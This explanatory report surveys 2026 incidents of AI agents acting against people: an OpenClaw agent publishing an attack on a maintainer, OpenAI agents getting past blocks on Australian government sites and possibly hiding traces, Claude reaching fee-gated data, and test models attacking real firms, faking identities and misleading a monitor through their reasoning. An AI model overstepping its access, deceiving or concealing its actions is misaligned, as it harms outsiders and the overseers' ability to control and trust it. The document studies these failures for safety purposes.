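Rathbun's job was to find bugs in science-related projects, fix them and propose the changes. The operator had it set up timed reminders to check for mentions and answer comments, and told it to blog often about its work. Most of the operator's messages were five to ten words long. When the agent reported a comment on one of its proposals, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me".

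Much of what the agent did after the rejection was therefore authorised. It was allowed to answer Shambaugh, write a blog post about the episode and publish it without showing it to anyone. Attacking Shambaugh's character was not authorised, and the agent's standing instructions included the line "Don't be an asshole." According to the operator, nobody instructed the agent to attack Shambaugh's profile or reviewed the post before it was published.

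The virtual machine protected the operator from the agent's mistakes but not anyone else, because the agent still had a working GitHub account and a public website. The blog was also a poor way to supervise the agent. The operator had wanted a blog so they could follow the work without receiving messages, which meant they could learn of a harmful post only once it was public.

When the agent reported negative reactions to its comment, the operator replied, "you should act more professional". The agent kept running for six days after the attack, and the operator has not explained why. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator's apology to Shambaugh, which begins "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you".

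### Instructions that could lead to an attack

An OpenClaw agent takes its character from a text file called SOUL.md, which it reads at the start of each session. The operator published Rathbun's file. Several of its lines could have pushed a model towards the attack, though the file doesn't mention retaliation, maintainers or rejected code.

| Instruction | How it could have contributed | Why it may not explain the attack |
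|---|---|---|
| "Your a scientific programming God!" | Makes a rejection look like the maintainer's error | An expert could also revise the work or move on |
| "Have strong opinions." | Favours a one-sided post | A strong opinion about the rule would have been enough |
| "Don't stand down." | Calls for resistance, and warns against humans who "bully or intimidate" | Applies only if the agent is right |
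| "Be resourceful." | Encourages research, and puts asking last | Concerns reading files and documentation |
| "Call things out." | Encourages open accusation | Concerns warning the user, with "charm over cruelty" |
| "Champion Free Speech." | Favours publishing | Does not require a post about anybody |
| "Everything else is fair game." | Permits anything outside two prohibitions | One of the two is the ban on being an asshole |

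The line "Don't stand down" is the most likely cause, because it is the only one about conflict with a person. The condition attached to it probably didn't restrain the model, which had just read that it was a programming god and had measured a 36% gain, and so had little reason to conclude that it might be wrong.

The agent did not follow all of the file's instructions. One line reads "Brevity is mandatory" and calls for a single sentence wherever one will do, but the agent wrote 1,100 words. It also broke the rule against being an asshole, which the file calls "the only real rule".

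In Weiss's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, Shambaugh gave an explanation that fits this pattern. He said that such a file gives the model a role, and the model then produces text consistent with that role. The internet is full of opinionated people who lash out when crossed, so a model playing an opinionated programming genius may do the same. "I don't think it was that far outside the rails," he said. On this account, the individual rules matter less than the character they describe together, and a ban on rudeness may have little effect if the rest of the file describes a rude person.

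The file is still mild compared with the prompts people write to make models misbehave. Shambaugh found no sign of jailbreaking, the use of elaborate prompts to get around a model's safety training. Theahura, a blogger he quotes, called the file "a very tame configuration" and pointed out that it contained no instruction to be malicious.

The operator may not have written all of the file. OpenClaw's default version includes instructions to have opinions and to be resourceful before asking, along with an invitation for agents to rewrite the file as they learn who they are. The operator could not say when the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" were added. The agent may have picked up some of its attitudes on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that the operator had connected it to early on.

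The spelling suggests that a person wrote at least one of those two lines. The free speech instruction refers to the "1st ammendment", and Shambaugh lists it with "Your a scientific programming God!" as having a distinctly human voice. The punctuation is weaker evidence about the other line. In the copy Shambaugh published, the paragraph beginning "Don't stand down" has curly apostrophes, while almost all the others in the file are straight. Shambaugh took curly apostrophes in the operator's statement as a sign that somebody had written it in a word processor. By the same reasoning, somebody may have pasted that paragraph into the file. The agent was also instructed to tell the user whenever it changed the file, so if it obeyed, the operator should have heard about any edits it made.

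### Was anyone directing the agent?

Shambaugh asked readers to help analyse the account's behaviour, and one of them, Robert Lehmann, showed him how to extract its activity from GitHub. According to Shambaugh's third post, the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The attack appeared eight hours into this 59-hour stretch.

Nobody works at an even pace for 59 hours, so software must have produced most of the activity. But the attack took up only an hour or two of that period, and Shambaugh acknowledged to Weiss that a person could have steered the agent for part of the time. He also plotted the activity by time of day, which might have shown when an operator was awake. But the agent was often answering other people, so he thought the plot mostly reflected when GitHub's American users were active.

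The speed and style of the posts are good evidence that a model wrote them. The agent researched Shambaugh and published posts of about 1,000 words back to back, faster than a person could have done by hand. The text has the headings, bold type and uniform tone typical of AI writing, whereas the operator's statement wanders and contains spelling mistakes. But speed and style don't show whether a human asked for the attack, because a model told to "write a post exposing this guy" would have produced the same kind of text just as quickly.

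In the fourth post Shambaugh sets out the possibilities and puts odds on each.

| Possibility | Shambaugh's odds | Some of the evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acted without instruction or approval | 75% | Continuous activity, the operator's denial, the personality file, the later apology |
| The operator ordered or approved the attack | 20% | The operator is anonymous, could message the agent throughout, and waited six days to come forward |
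| A human wrote the post or prompted it in a chat window, with no agent involved | 5% | No agent was known to have done this before, and humans often pose as agents on Moltbook |

On the last point, Shambaugh cited an early estimate from Tsinghua University that humans posing as bots accounted for 54% of Moltbook's activity. He also considered money as a motive, because someone launched a RATHBUN cryptocurrency an hour or two after the story began to spread on the forum Hacker News. He thought unconnected opportunists were more likely to be behind the coin.

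Some of Shambaugh's evidence that the agent acted autonomously is weaker than the activity record. He cites the agent's remark that its operator had corrected it only after the incident. But the agent claimed in the same comment to have deployed itself, and Shambaugh had warned in his third post against giving the comment much weight. He also takes the attack staying online after the apology as a sign that no operator was present, but the operator admits to receiving and answering the agent's messages about the reaction. The operator may not have cared, which is as consistent with an approved attack as with an agent left to itself.

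Daniel Feenberg raised the same doubt in a comment on *Malicious AI* (2026), a post by the security writer Bruce Schneier that linked to the story. He objected that "we don't know it is 'autonomous' unless we see the prompt". Weiss had called the episode "agentic cyberbullying", but Gizmodo headlined its article *It's Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied*.

The prompt probably can't be recovered. The operator deleted the virtual machine and the server, which left the agent's internals "unrecoverable", as quoted by Slashdot. This presumably destroyed OpenClaw's saved session history, which could have shown what the operator typed before the attack. The companies whose models the agent used may have kept some of its prompts, but nobody has established which model wrote the post. Even complete logs from the operator would not have been conclusive, because the operator could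 have edited them first.

The 20% is a personal estimate, and it may be a little low. Only the operator knows whether they ordered the attack, and they have an obvious reason to deny it and destroyed the evidence. Still, nothing contradicts the denial, and the operator volunteered some unflattering details, such as the instruction "You respond, dont ask me", which someone defending themselves seems unlikely to invent.

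If the operator did not order the attack, it is still unclear how much the personality file contributed to it. AI Weirdness' *It's 11:00 pm. Do you know where your AI agent is* finds the file not obviously weird or hostile, and suggests that the behaviour may have emerged without anyone trying to produce it. It argues that because models learn from a great deal of fiction, they seize on details that feed a story and tend to escalate when they meet resistance. The log is consistent with this explanation, since it describes a closed proposal as a war with a counterattack and a cause. But it is also consistent with the agent having been influenced by the line "Don't stand down" in its personality file.

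An experiment could help separate the two. Researchers could give one model the same rejection many times, using Rathbun's file, OpenClaw's default, or Rathbun's file with only the two suspect lines removed, and count the attacks in each case. The counts would show how the file affects that model's behavior. They would not establish for certain what happened in February, because the operator kept switching models and the agent may have retained material from earlier sessions.

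Shambaugh thinks that exactly how autonomous the agent was matters little to the public. Either someone has a cheap and untraceable tool for harassment, he argues, or an agent chose by itself to attack a person who stood in its way. Both are bad, as he says, but they call for different remedies. Gentler default instructions might have kept an agent from attacking on its own, but they would not stop an operator who wanted the attack.

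### The effect on Shambaugh and on matplotlib

Shambaugh spent hours the same day writing a reply, hoping to get his version out before the agent's took hold. He believes it worked, though his impression is that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to its blog rather than to his account or the GitHub discussion.

The technology news site Ars Technica then published an article about the incident containing quotations that Shambaugh had never written. His blog blocks AI programs from reading it, and he guessed that a chatbot had invented the quotations when it could not open the page. Ars Technica admitted that the quotations were AI-generated and withdrew the article.

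In his posts Shambaugh calls the attack defamatory, but when Weiss interviewed him on 9 March, he said he did not consider it libellous because the false parts were not seriously damaging. He added that some of the accusations would have been fair if he had rejected a person for belonging to a group. The attack had not bothered him, but he worried that strangers would believe it. He was more eager than before to volunteer for matplotlib.

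He also thought he had been lucky, and wrote that "the next thousand people won't be ready." He already knew how OpenClaw agents worked, so he never feared that an angry and possibly violent person was behind the post. He had also had his personal details removed from data brokers' websites, which limited what an agent could find.

Matplotlib appears to have kept its rules unchanged. According to Hoodline, the rules already forbade automated posting of AI output and reserved some tasks for human newcomers. In his reply on GitHub, Shambaugh asked agents not to lobby the maintainers about the policy and said it would change as AI became more reliable. The operator shut Rathbun down at Shambaugh's request. Shambaugh also asked GitHub to preserve the account as a public record.

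The rule worked here partly because Rathbun's website openly described it as an AI agent. Shambaugh told Weiss that Rathbun's writing had also revealed this, but that writing would become a much less useful sign over time. An agent that didn't disclose that it was an AI and wrote more like a person might have had its change reviewed as a newcomer's work.

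## OpenAI research agents enter Australian government websites (June 2026)

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines entered an Australian government website and read non-public files. OpenAI was running the agent internally as part of training and testing its models, so this counts as a test, but the website was live. A person may have ordered the attack in MJ Rathbun's case, but that is unlikely here because OpenAI accepts that its models "took actions we did not intend".

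### What the agent reached

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a chronology drawn from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public medical data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a statistics agency. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website run by the government agency Services Australia. Anyone can use the site to generate reports on spending on medicines and on the use of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

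Trying this website was good research, since it exists to answer questions like the agent's. But the website refused the agent's requests. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it had done so repeatedly and that the agent had found a way around the blocks. A human researcher would probably have written to the agency or made do with figures it had already published.

OpenAI later told Services Australia by email that the model had read parts of the service's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server and read it back. It said it had found no evidence that the model saw patients' records, personal information or credentials, deleted data or kept any lasting access. Australian officials knew of no access to personal Medicare information, according to the AI Incident Database. The non-public files therefore seem to have been about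 how the website worked, and it is hard to see how the agent could have learned from them what Australia spends on medicines.

For a few days it was uncertain whether the agent had broken in. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, used archived copies of the website to argue that the site let visitors in without a password. The files the agent wrote might have been charts that the service produced for every visitor. A former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it was "still unclear" whether this was a hack in the normal sense. Martin wrote before ministers released OpenAI's email. The lack of a password would explain how the agent reached the statistics, but not the test file. OpenAI itself had also reported a security vulnerability, which Services Australia then confirmed.

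OpenAI's agents had also reached systems at the New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics, the Victorian Department of Health and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, report that OpenAI did not think the Institute's case serious enough to disclose, because the activity "seemed consistent with public access". That is hard to reconcile with the chronology, which describes an attempt to get non-public data. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, also found public records of agents probing the Institute's website with attack techniques in May and June, and linked those agents to OpenAI. OpenAI may have judged the case by its result, since the attempt to get the non-public data failed.

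### The assignment

The agent in June was working on a question about public spending, and nothing in the task called for an intrusion. TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026) attributes the same description of the task to Albanese. In a capture-the-flag exercise, by contrast, the model is told to break into something, and the dispute is about which system it was supposed to attack. Transluce wrote that the agents it studied had used attack techniques during "mundane data retrieval tasks which were not cyber-related".

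An OpenAI spokesperson made a similar point in the company's defence, saying that most of the activity it had reviewed was routine research, and that some involved government websites because the models often treat them as authoritative sources. That is surely true, but it also means that an agent prone to pushing past obstacles will keep meeting them on government servers. Over the summer, OpenAI's agents also tried unsuccessfully to breach the US Department of Education's website and copied public data from the US Securities and Exchange Commission without authorisation from their trainers.

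The case also shows that an agent can attack a system without being told to attack anything. It does not refute Anthropic's argument that intrusions like those in its security tests were unlikely in ordinary use, because the agent was an OpenAI model without the usual safeguards of public models.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* that Transluce found signs of the activity continuing as late as September, possibly including an attack on a cryptocurrency exchange. If OpenAI's agents were responsible, the safeguards the company had added since July were incomplete or too late.

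### How Australia found out

OpenAI discovered the intrusion in mid-August while reviewing billions of earlier training and evaluation runs. It was looking for other cases after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent entered the Medicare statistics service |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team had documented the incident |
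| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff read the email |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirmed the vulnerability and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency |
| 19 September | The news had reached the prime minister's office |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details |
| 23 September | Albanese told the public |
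| 29 September | OpenAI apologised |

OpenAI took 84 days to give notice, three more than Anthropic took over the false police tip. For roughly the first eight weeks, OpenAI did not know what its agent had done. The company has said its current monitoring would have detected the activity and alerted staff for urgent review, so the monitoring in June evidently did not.

OpenAI knew about the incident for the last four weeks of the delay but was still investigating. It said it wanted to give the government a full account. Anthropic gave much the same reason for its delay over the police tip, but waiting was riskier in the Australian case because the vulnerability was still there when Services Australia checked in September, and anyone else could have found it in the meantime. The agency needed only the website's name and a short description of the problem to start protecting it.

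Albanese also complained that OpenAI had relied on one message to a generic inbox. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting, the email had five paragraphs and was signed off "Best". The inbox was for security tips from the public, such as an outsider noticing a weakness, but OpenAI was reporting that its own model had exploited one. Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September and said that Altman had not mentioned the incident.

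The government was also slow. Staff checked the inbox once a day and opened the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the officials who coordinate cybersecurity. OpenAI had offered a briefing and supporting evidence in its first message, but Services Australia did not ask for details until twelve days later. Some staff also worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. Albanese's criticism of the 84 days is fair, but the government was more responsible than OpenAI for the further 13 days the public waited.

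Albanese called the breach "obviously unacceptable" when he announced it, and said there had been no broader compromise of the country's network. In its apology, OpenAI wrote that it "should have shared preliminary findings sooner", and it promised that its chief strategy officer would appear before parliament. The government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and the incident strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027.

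### Whether the agents meant to hide

Two days after the apology, the cybersecurity firm Asymmetric Security published an analysis of OpenAI agents' activity between March and September, on Australian government websites and elsewhere. According to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI agents obscured hacking activity targeting government websites* (2026), the firm found that the agents collected data from 55 websites. Collecting data from a website is usually legitimate, so the figure is not a count of break-ins.

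Asymmetric also found that some steps the agents took concealed their activity. Some news outlets presented this as a cover-up in their headlines, including The Straits Times in *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says* (2026). In the same article, The Straits Times reported that Asymmetric could not determine whether the concealment was deliberate.

The question is hard because one action can serve a research task and also leave less of a record. A log records the action but not the reason for it. An investigator could ask a person why they did it and look for a motive, such as fear of punishment. An agent's own explanation is poor evidence, as the explanations from Replit's and PocketOS's agents showed.

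There is some reason to suspect intent. In late August, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had sometimes tried, without success, to erase or change their activity logs during internal tests. Altering a log doesn't help answer a research question, so these attempts are hard to dismiss as a side effect of research. But the tests don't establish what the agents were doing on the Australian websites, and models from different companies may differ. Anthropic maintains that Claude never tried to conceal evidence in its own security-test incidents.

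OpenAI could investigate further by reading the agents' reasoning traces, though these are not always reliable. It could also repeat the research task many times on a practice copy of the website, telling the agent in half the runs that staff would review its activity. More frequent concealing steps in those runs would suggest an attempt to avoid review, while an unchanged rate would make a side effect more likely.

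### Claude and the data behind a fee

Anthropic's October report on unintended actions contains smaller cases of the same kind, which it classes as persistence. In one group of cases, Claude reached data that required an access token or a fee. In another, it got past limits in its own tool for fetching web pages, and in a third, it used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Anthropic left out the organisations' names and many details, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. This is reasonable, but outsiders have to take much of the report on trust.

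One case that became public later belongs to the group involving a fee. *Anthropic's Claude bypassed a paywall to access Georgia voter data without authorization* (Curi and Isenstadt, 2026) reports that Claude took vote counts that the state of Georgia normally sells while working on an internal statistics project. Anthropic's spokesperson said the job was to collect public data and that the model gained access to the paid dashboard "without being asked to". The figures were totals, and Claude did not enter the voter registration system or change any records. Curi and Isenstadt do not connect the case with the October report, though Anthropic had notified Georgia and the White House weeks earlier.

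Georgia's officials then disputed that there had been a paywall to bypass. According to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude AI Reached Georgia's Election Data* (2026), the secretary of state's office said the information was available on its free public Data Hub. If so, the state lost no money, and Claude could have got the same numbers from another page. That reduces the harm but hardly changes how Claude's action should be judged, since by Anthropic's account the route it took normally required payment.

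The instruction to "pull public data" was ambiguous, because data that anyone may buy is public in one sense. An agent might reasonably look at such data, but the instruction did not authorize it to avoid paying. Fowler's agent spent money and Claude avoided paying, both without asking the user. In each case, a short message giving the price and asking whether to buy would have been enough.

Anthropic's judgement that the cases in the October report had minimal impact seems right about their consequences. Nobody appears to have lost anything important in the case involving election statistics. The judgement is less reassuring about what users can expect, because far more people ask agents to collect statistics than to attack a practice network. Running commands on another organisation's server also sounds serious whatever the result, and without the details a reader cannot tell how close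 that case came to doing damage.

### Why stopping loses

An agent told to "get this information" succeeds only if it returns with the information. If it reports that the website refused its request, it has failed the task, even if it behaved properly. Web pages often fail, and users want an agent to try again or look elsewhere when they do. A refusal can look much like a fault because both arrive as error messages, so the agent has to work out which ones mean it should stop.

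Training can strengthen the tendency. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Suppose an agent must find a spending figure and the obvious website blocks it. A second permitted source has the figure 60% of the time, and a way around the block works 30% of the time. The table uses these invented numbers to show the average score for four courses of action under three ways of grading.

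| Course of action | Only the figure scores (1 point) | An honest report of the block also scores 0.5 | The same, but any attempt to get around the block scores 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop and report | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Try the way around, then report | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0 |
| Try the second source, then report | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Try the second source, then the way around, then report | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.6 |

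In the bottom-right cell, the agent gets the figure from the second source in 60% of attempts and scores zero in the other 40% because it tries to get around the block.

Under the first way of grading, the last course of action scores best. It resembles what the agent did in Australia, where it tried one source, moved to another and then got around the second one's blocks. Giving half a point for an honest report does not change the ranking, because an agent can try to get around the block and still report it if that fails. Giving a full point would remove the advantage, since every course would then average 1. But the agent would also have no reason to try the second source, and might give up at the first error.

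Only the third way of grading favours the behaviour most users want, and it requires the grader to check the agent's steps as well as its answer and to notice workarounds. Once the second source has failed, reporting the block scores 0.5 and an unnoticed workaround attempt averages 0.65, so trying a workaround scores higher on average unless the grader catches more than 23% of attempts. For a more capable model whose workarounds succeed 90% of the time, the grader would have to catch more than 47%. Whether OpenAI scored the medicines task in any of these ways is unknown, so the calculation explains a tendency but not this particular run.

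A user can tell the agent that stopping is acceptable by adding a sentence to the request, such as "If a site refuses access or charges a fee, tell me which one, and I will treat that as a complete answer." This probably helps, but an agent can still ignore the instruction, as one did with Lemkin's code freeze.

### Cutting off the live web

In response, OpenAI replaced live internet access in these research environments with stored copies of web pages, and Anthropic suspended live access for all its internal evaluations. An agent that reads a stored copy cannot enter the server behind it, whatever it tries. Aviv Nahum, chief executive of the security company Above Security, told Smalley and Greig that "the thing you are trying to contain" should not be responsible for containing itself.

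Testing agents on stored copies of websites protects outsiders but makes the tests less informative. A saved page cannot reject a request as the Medicare service did, so researchers who want to know how an agent reacts to a refusal have to build a practice website that rejects requests. Customers use agents largely because agents can work on the live web.

The suspension at Anthropic would not have prevented the Georgia case, because Claude was doing internal work rather than taking part in an evaluation. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company had since added measures "to block these kinds of actions".

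## Security tests in which models attacked real organisations (2026)

In several security tests in 2026, testers gave models a capture-the-flag exercise against an invented company or a practice network, and some of the models attacked real organisations and people who had no part in it. The testers had asked these models to break into systems, but not to attack those targets. OpenAI's research agents, by contrast, broke into government websites while pursuing a harmless assignment.

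On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had left an isolated test environment and entered the live systems of Hugging Face. Anthropic began searching its own test records two days later and published its findings on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). A Meta model also hacked a real company during a safety test, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*. Anthropic has published by far the most detail, including the results of replaying the incidents many times.

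### Four incidents at Anthropic

Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. It later found a fourth, from January, that the first search had missed. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts turned up nothing else as severe. All four happened in exercises built by the same testing partner, Irregular, and the models ran without the cyber safeguards used in Anthropic's public products.

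The prompts told the model that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left a connection open. The prompts also set no limits on where the model could look for the hidden item.

| Model | What it did outside the exercise | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the invented one, and took user data | Recognised that the company was real and carried on |
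| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model got into a security company's database | Briefly concluded that the internet looked real, then reasoned its way back to a simulation |
| An internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's system | Eventually recognised a real company and stopped |
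| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into a third party's machine and read one person's personal information | Treated the machine as part of the exercise almost throughout |

Anthropic contacted the first three organisations three days after finding the incidents, but the earliest attack dated from April. The two organisations it reached had not noticed anything. Anthropic later took much longer to tell the Philadelphia police about the false tip.

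The Opus 4.6 case differs from the others because the model tried to quit. It had accidentally made its own target unreachable, recognised that the exercise was now impossible, and issued the command to end it. A fault in the harness kept the command from working. The model tried seven more times during the session, and between attempts it looked for other ways to finish. An order to stop also had no effect in Yue's case, but that order did not come from the model.

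### A false statement in place of a limit

The statement "You have no internet access" describes the test environment but gives the model no instruction. A model that reads it and then reaches a working website can conclude that the statement is wrong or that the website is fake. The website could plausibly be fake, since security exercises often contain realistic imitations. The instruction "Do not access the internet" would have applied in either case.

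In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, Anthropic asks outside testers to phrase boundaries as instructions, list what is in and out of scope, and check that the exercise has a solution.

The false statement cannot explain everything, because Opus 4.7 had read it and still described the company's website as real. Its mistake concerned permission. When Anthropic later replayed the incident and asked whether the company was real, the model answered yes 89% of the time. When asked whether it had authorisation, it answered yes 75% of the time, usually explaining that a real company had probably made an arrangement with the organisers. When asked who had granted the authorisation, it conceded every time that the actions were not permitted. It had hardly raised the question of permission during the attack.

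### Anthropic's judgement in July

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It said the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that they were in a simulation. Anthropic criticised how far Mythos 5 had gone to publish its package, but was cautiously optimistic because the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped once it recognised a real target.

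The Next Web later reached a similar view for a different reason, arguing that the involvement of one testing partner in all four incidents pointed to a problem in how companies commission tests. This explains well how the models reached real systems, but it is a weaker explanation of what they did there, because models given the same false statement then behaved quite differently.

By 31 August, Anthropic was describing a failure of operational security and two alignment problems, which it defined in its full assessment in September. *Biased reasoning* means interpreting evidence selectively, in ways that help justify what the model is already doing. *Recklessness* means continuing the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic still traced the incidents to a configuration error in the first instance, but it withdrew its claim about what Claude believed, writing that it should not have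 made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

### The evidence that changed the explanation

For part of the new evidence, Anthropic showed each result that Mythos 5 had received during the incident to a fresh copy of the model, without any context. The fresh copies classified 79% of the results as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly identified real systems in only 1% of its actions. In 72%, it had described the results as part of the simulation, and in the rest it had not addressed whether the systems were real.

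This comparison probably exaggerates the bias. The fresh copies had not read that there was no internet access, and anyone who had would reasonably have been more sceptical. The 1% figure also covers only what the model happened to write while working, whereas the copies had to answer a direct question.

The replays are better evidence because they change one thing at a time. Researchers cut the record of an incident at a chosen point, edit what the model has just seen, let the model continue from there many times, and count how often it takes each action. In longer replays, another model simulates the outside world's responses, so nobody is harmed.

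| Model | Change before the replay | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | None | Acted against the real company in 69% of replays |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was years old | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system barring access | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the internet was real | Acted outside the exercise in about 45%, the same as without them |
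| Mythos 5 | One line stating that the system was live and not a replica | Never published the package by its original route, but looked for a simulated alternative in 22% |
| Research model | None, starting where it had originally stopped | Stopped within ten actions in 5.5% |
| Research model | A statement in its own reasoning that the target was real | 100% |
| Research model | A statement in its own reasoning that the internet was simulated | 0% |

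The Mythos 5 rows did most to undermine July's account. If the model had attacked because of a sincere mistake, better evidence that the target was real should have made it attack less often. When the model was about to commit to publishing the package, the added signs raised the share of replays in which it acknowledged that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But its actions hardly changed unless it saw an explicit statement that the system was live.

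Opus 4.7 responded to different information than the other model did. Proof that the company was real had no effect, because Opus 4.7 had already accepted that, but a notice about permission cut its activity by two thirds. An instruction limiting the exercise to named targets might have helped both models.

The position of such an instruction also matters. Anthropic inserted into the Mythos 5 record a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55% when one step came in between, and in 40% when three steps did. Without a reminder it never stopped. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and also found it in the Opus 4.7 and research-model incidents. Lemkin had noticed a similar pattern with Replit's agent, which resumed making unwanted changes when he went a few prompts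 without repeating his warnings.

The research model's good behaviour was mostly luck. If each stretch of ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of ending the attack, the model would have needed about 120 actions to reach a 50% chance of stopping. Anthropic does not know whether the chances are independent, and if they are not, the model might have continued indefinitely. The model had earlier examined at length whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. When Anthropic replayed that part of the run, the model reached the same conclusion 75% of the time.

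Anthropic got much better results by changing the research model's instructions to say that it could end a broken exercise without penalty if it gave a valid reason. With this change, every replay that started from the point where the original target had gone down ended within four turns. Of the replays that started later, when the model was already debating whether the internet was real, 40% ended within ten turns. The model had not been determined to attack anyone, but its original instructions gave it no acceptable way to fail.

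### Whether the model believed its own reasoning

Mythos 5 gave contradictory answers to direct questions. When it admitted some chance of real harm, often with a hedged estimate such as 10%, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of cases it withdrew the admission and said everything was simulated, and in 7% it stopped or limited its actions. It acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when told that its answer was a private note the operators would not read, compared with 13% otherwise.

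Anthropic also used tools that try to translate a model's internal activity into words. In 19% of the actions in which Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, these tools picked up a signal that the surroundings were real. The tools can produce made-up content, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. That disagreement doesn't affect the replay result, which is that the model's conduct stayed the same when its stated view changed.

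The stated view still misled one of Anthropic's internal monitors, a language model that reads transcripts afterwards. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident, but it flagged about half when Mythos 5's reasoning was removed.

### Why Mythos 5 stood out

Anthropic could not find a single cause, but it regrets its choice of which version of Mythos 5 to release. It had trained two. One had practised on tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, where the only rewarded behaviour was to accept failure. The other had not, and its training penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. Anthropic released the second version because its tests showed only a small difference between the two and employees found the second much more usable. It had also worried that the exercises made the model lazy.

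Anthropic now calls the choice a mistake. In a follow-up experiment, it resumed training from a midway point and included more exercises of this kind. The resulting model averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5.

Newer models did better in a simulated copy of the incidents. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 33% for Mythos 5.1 and 31% for Opus 5. These rates don't measure how often models act this way in real use, because the test software actively tried to provoke harmful actions. In every harmful run, the model had also described the situation as fake in some way, which was true of this test but not of the original incidents.

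A second test was closer to everyday work. It used programming and data tasks that a model could complete only by crossing the boundary of its test environment. Mythos 5 tried to do so in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the most likely model to do this, but in its own figures the older Sonnet 4.6 tried more often, in 70% of runs. So although Anthropic considers severe intrusions unlikely in ordinary use, models other than Mythos 5 also try to cross boundaries, and they do so outside security exercises. However, the tasks were designed to be impossible without crossing the boundary, and Anthropic does not know how often real tasks are.

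### The UK test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately connected its models to the internet and had not misinformed them about it. On 28 July 2026 its security staff noticed unusual data transfers leaving a test system and shut down every run within an hour. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published a week later, the institute had run one exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten runs an agent had acted against real people or organisations, for a total of 19 actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of these in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

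In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it considered harm narrowly avoided in several cases because avoiding it had depended on people being careful. Shambaugh was also reviewing a stranger's contribution, but that contributor openly described itself as an AI agent.

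Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence and no coordination between agents in its own incidents. The UK record also limits how far those findings can be generalised. In the UK test, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone challenged it in public. One agent left messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same exercise, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. Because the edit was a response to a challenge, it is harder to explain innocently than the concealing steps in the Australian intrusions.

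AISI accepted part of the responsibility. It had not told the agents to keep their internet use within the exercise or to leave outsiders alone, because it had assumed that safety training made such instructions unnecessary. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. But other agents went out of scope even though they had everything they needed to solve the exercise properly.

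### What the October investigations found

On 23 October AISI and Anthropic published separate studies of the UK incident. Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

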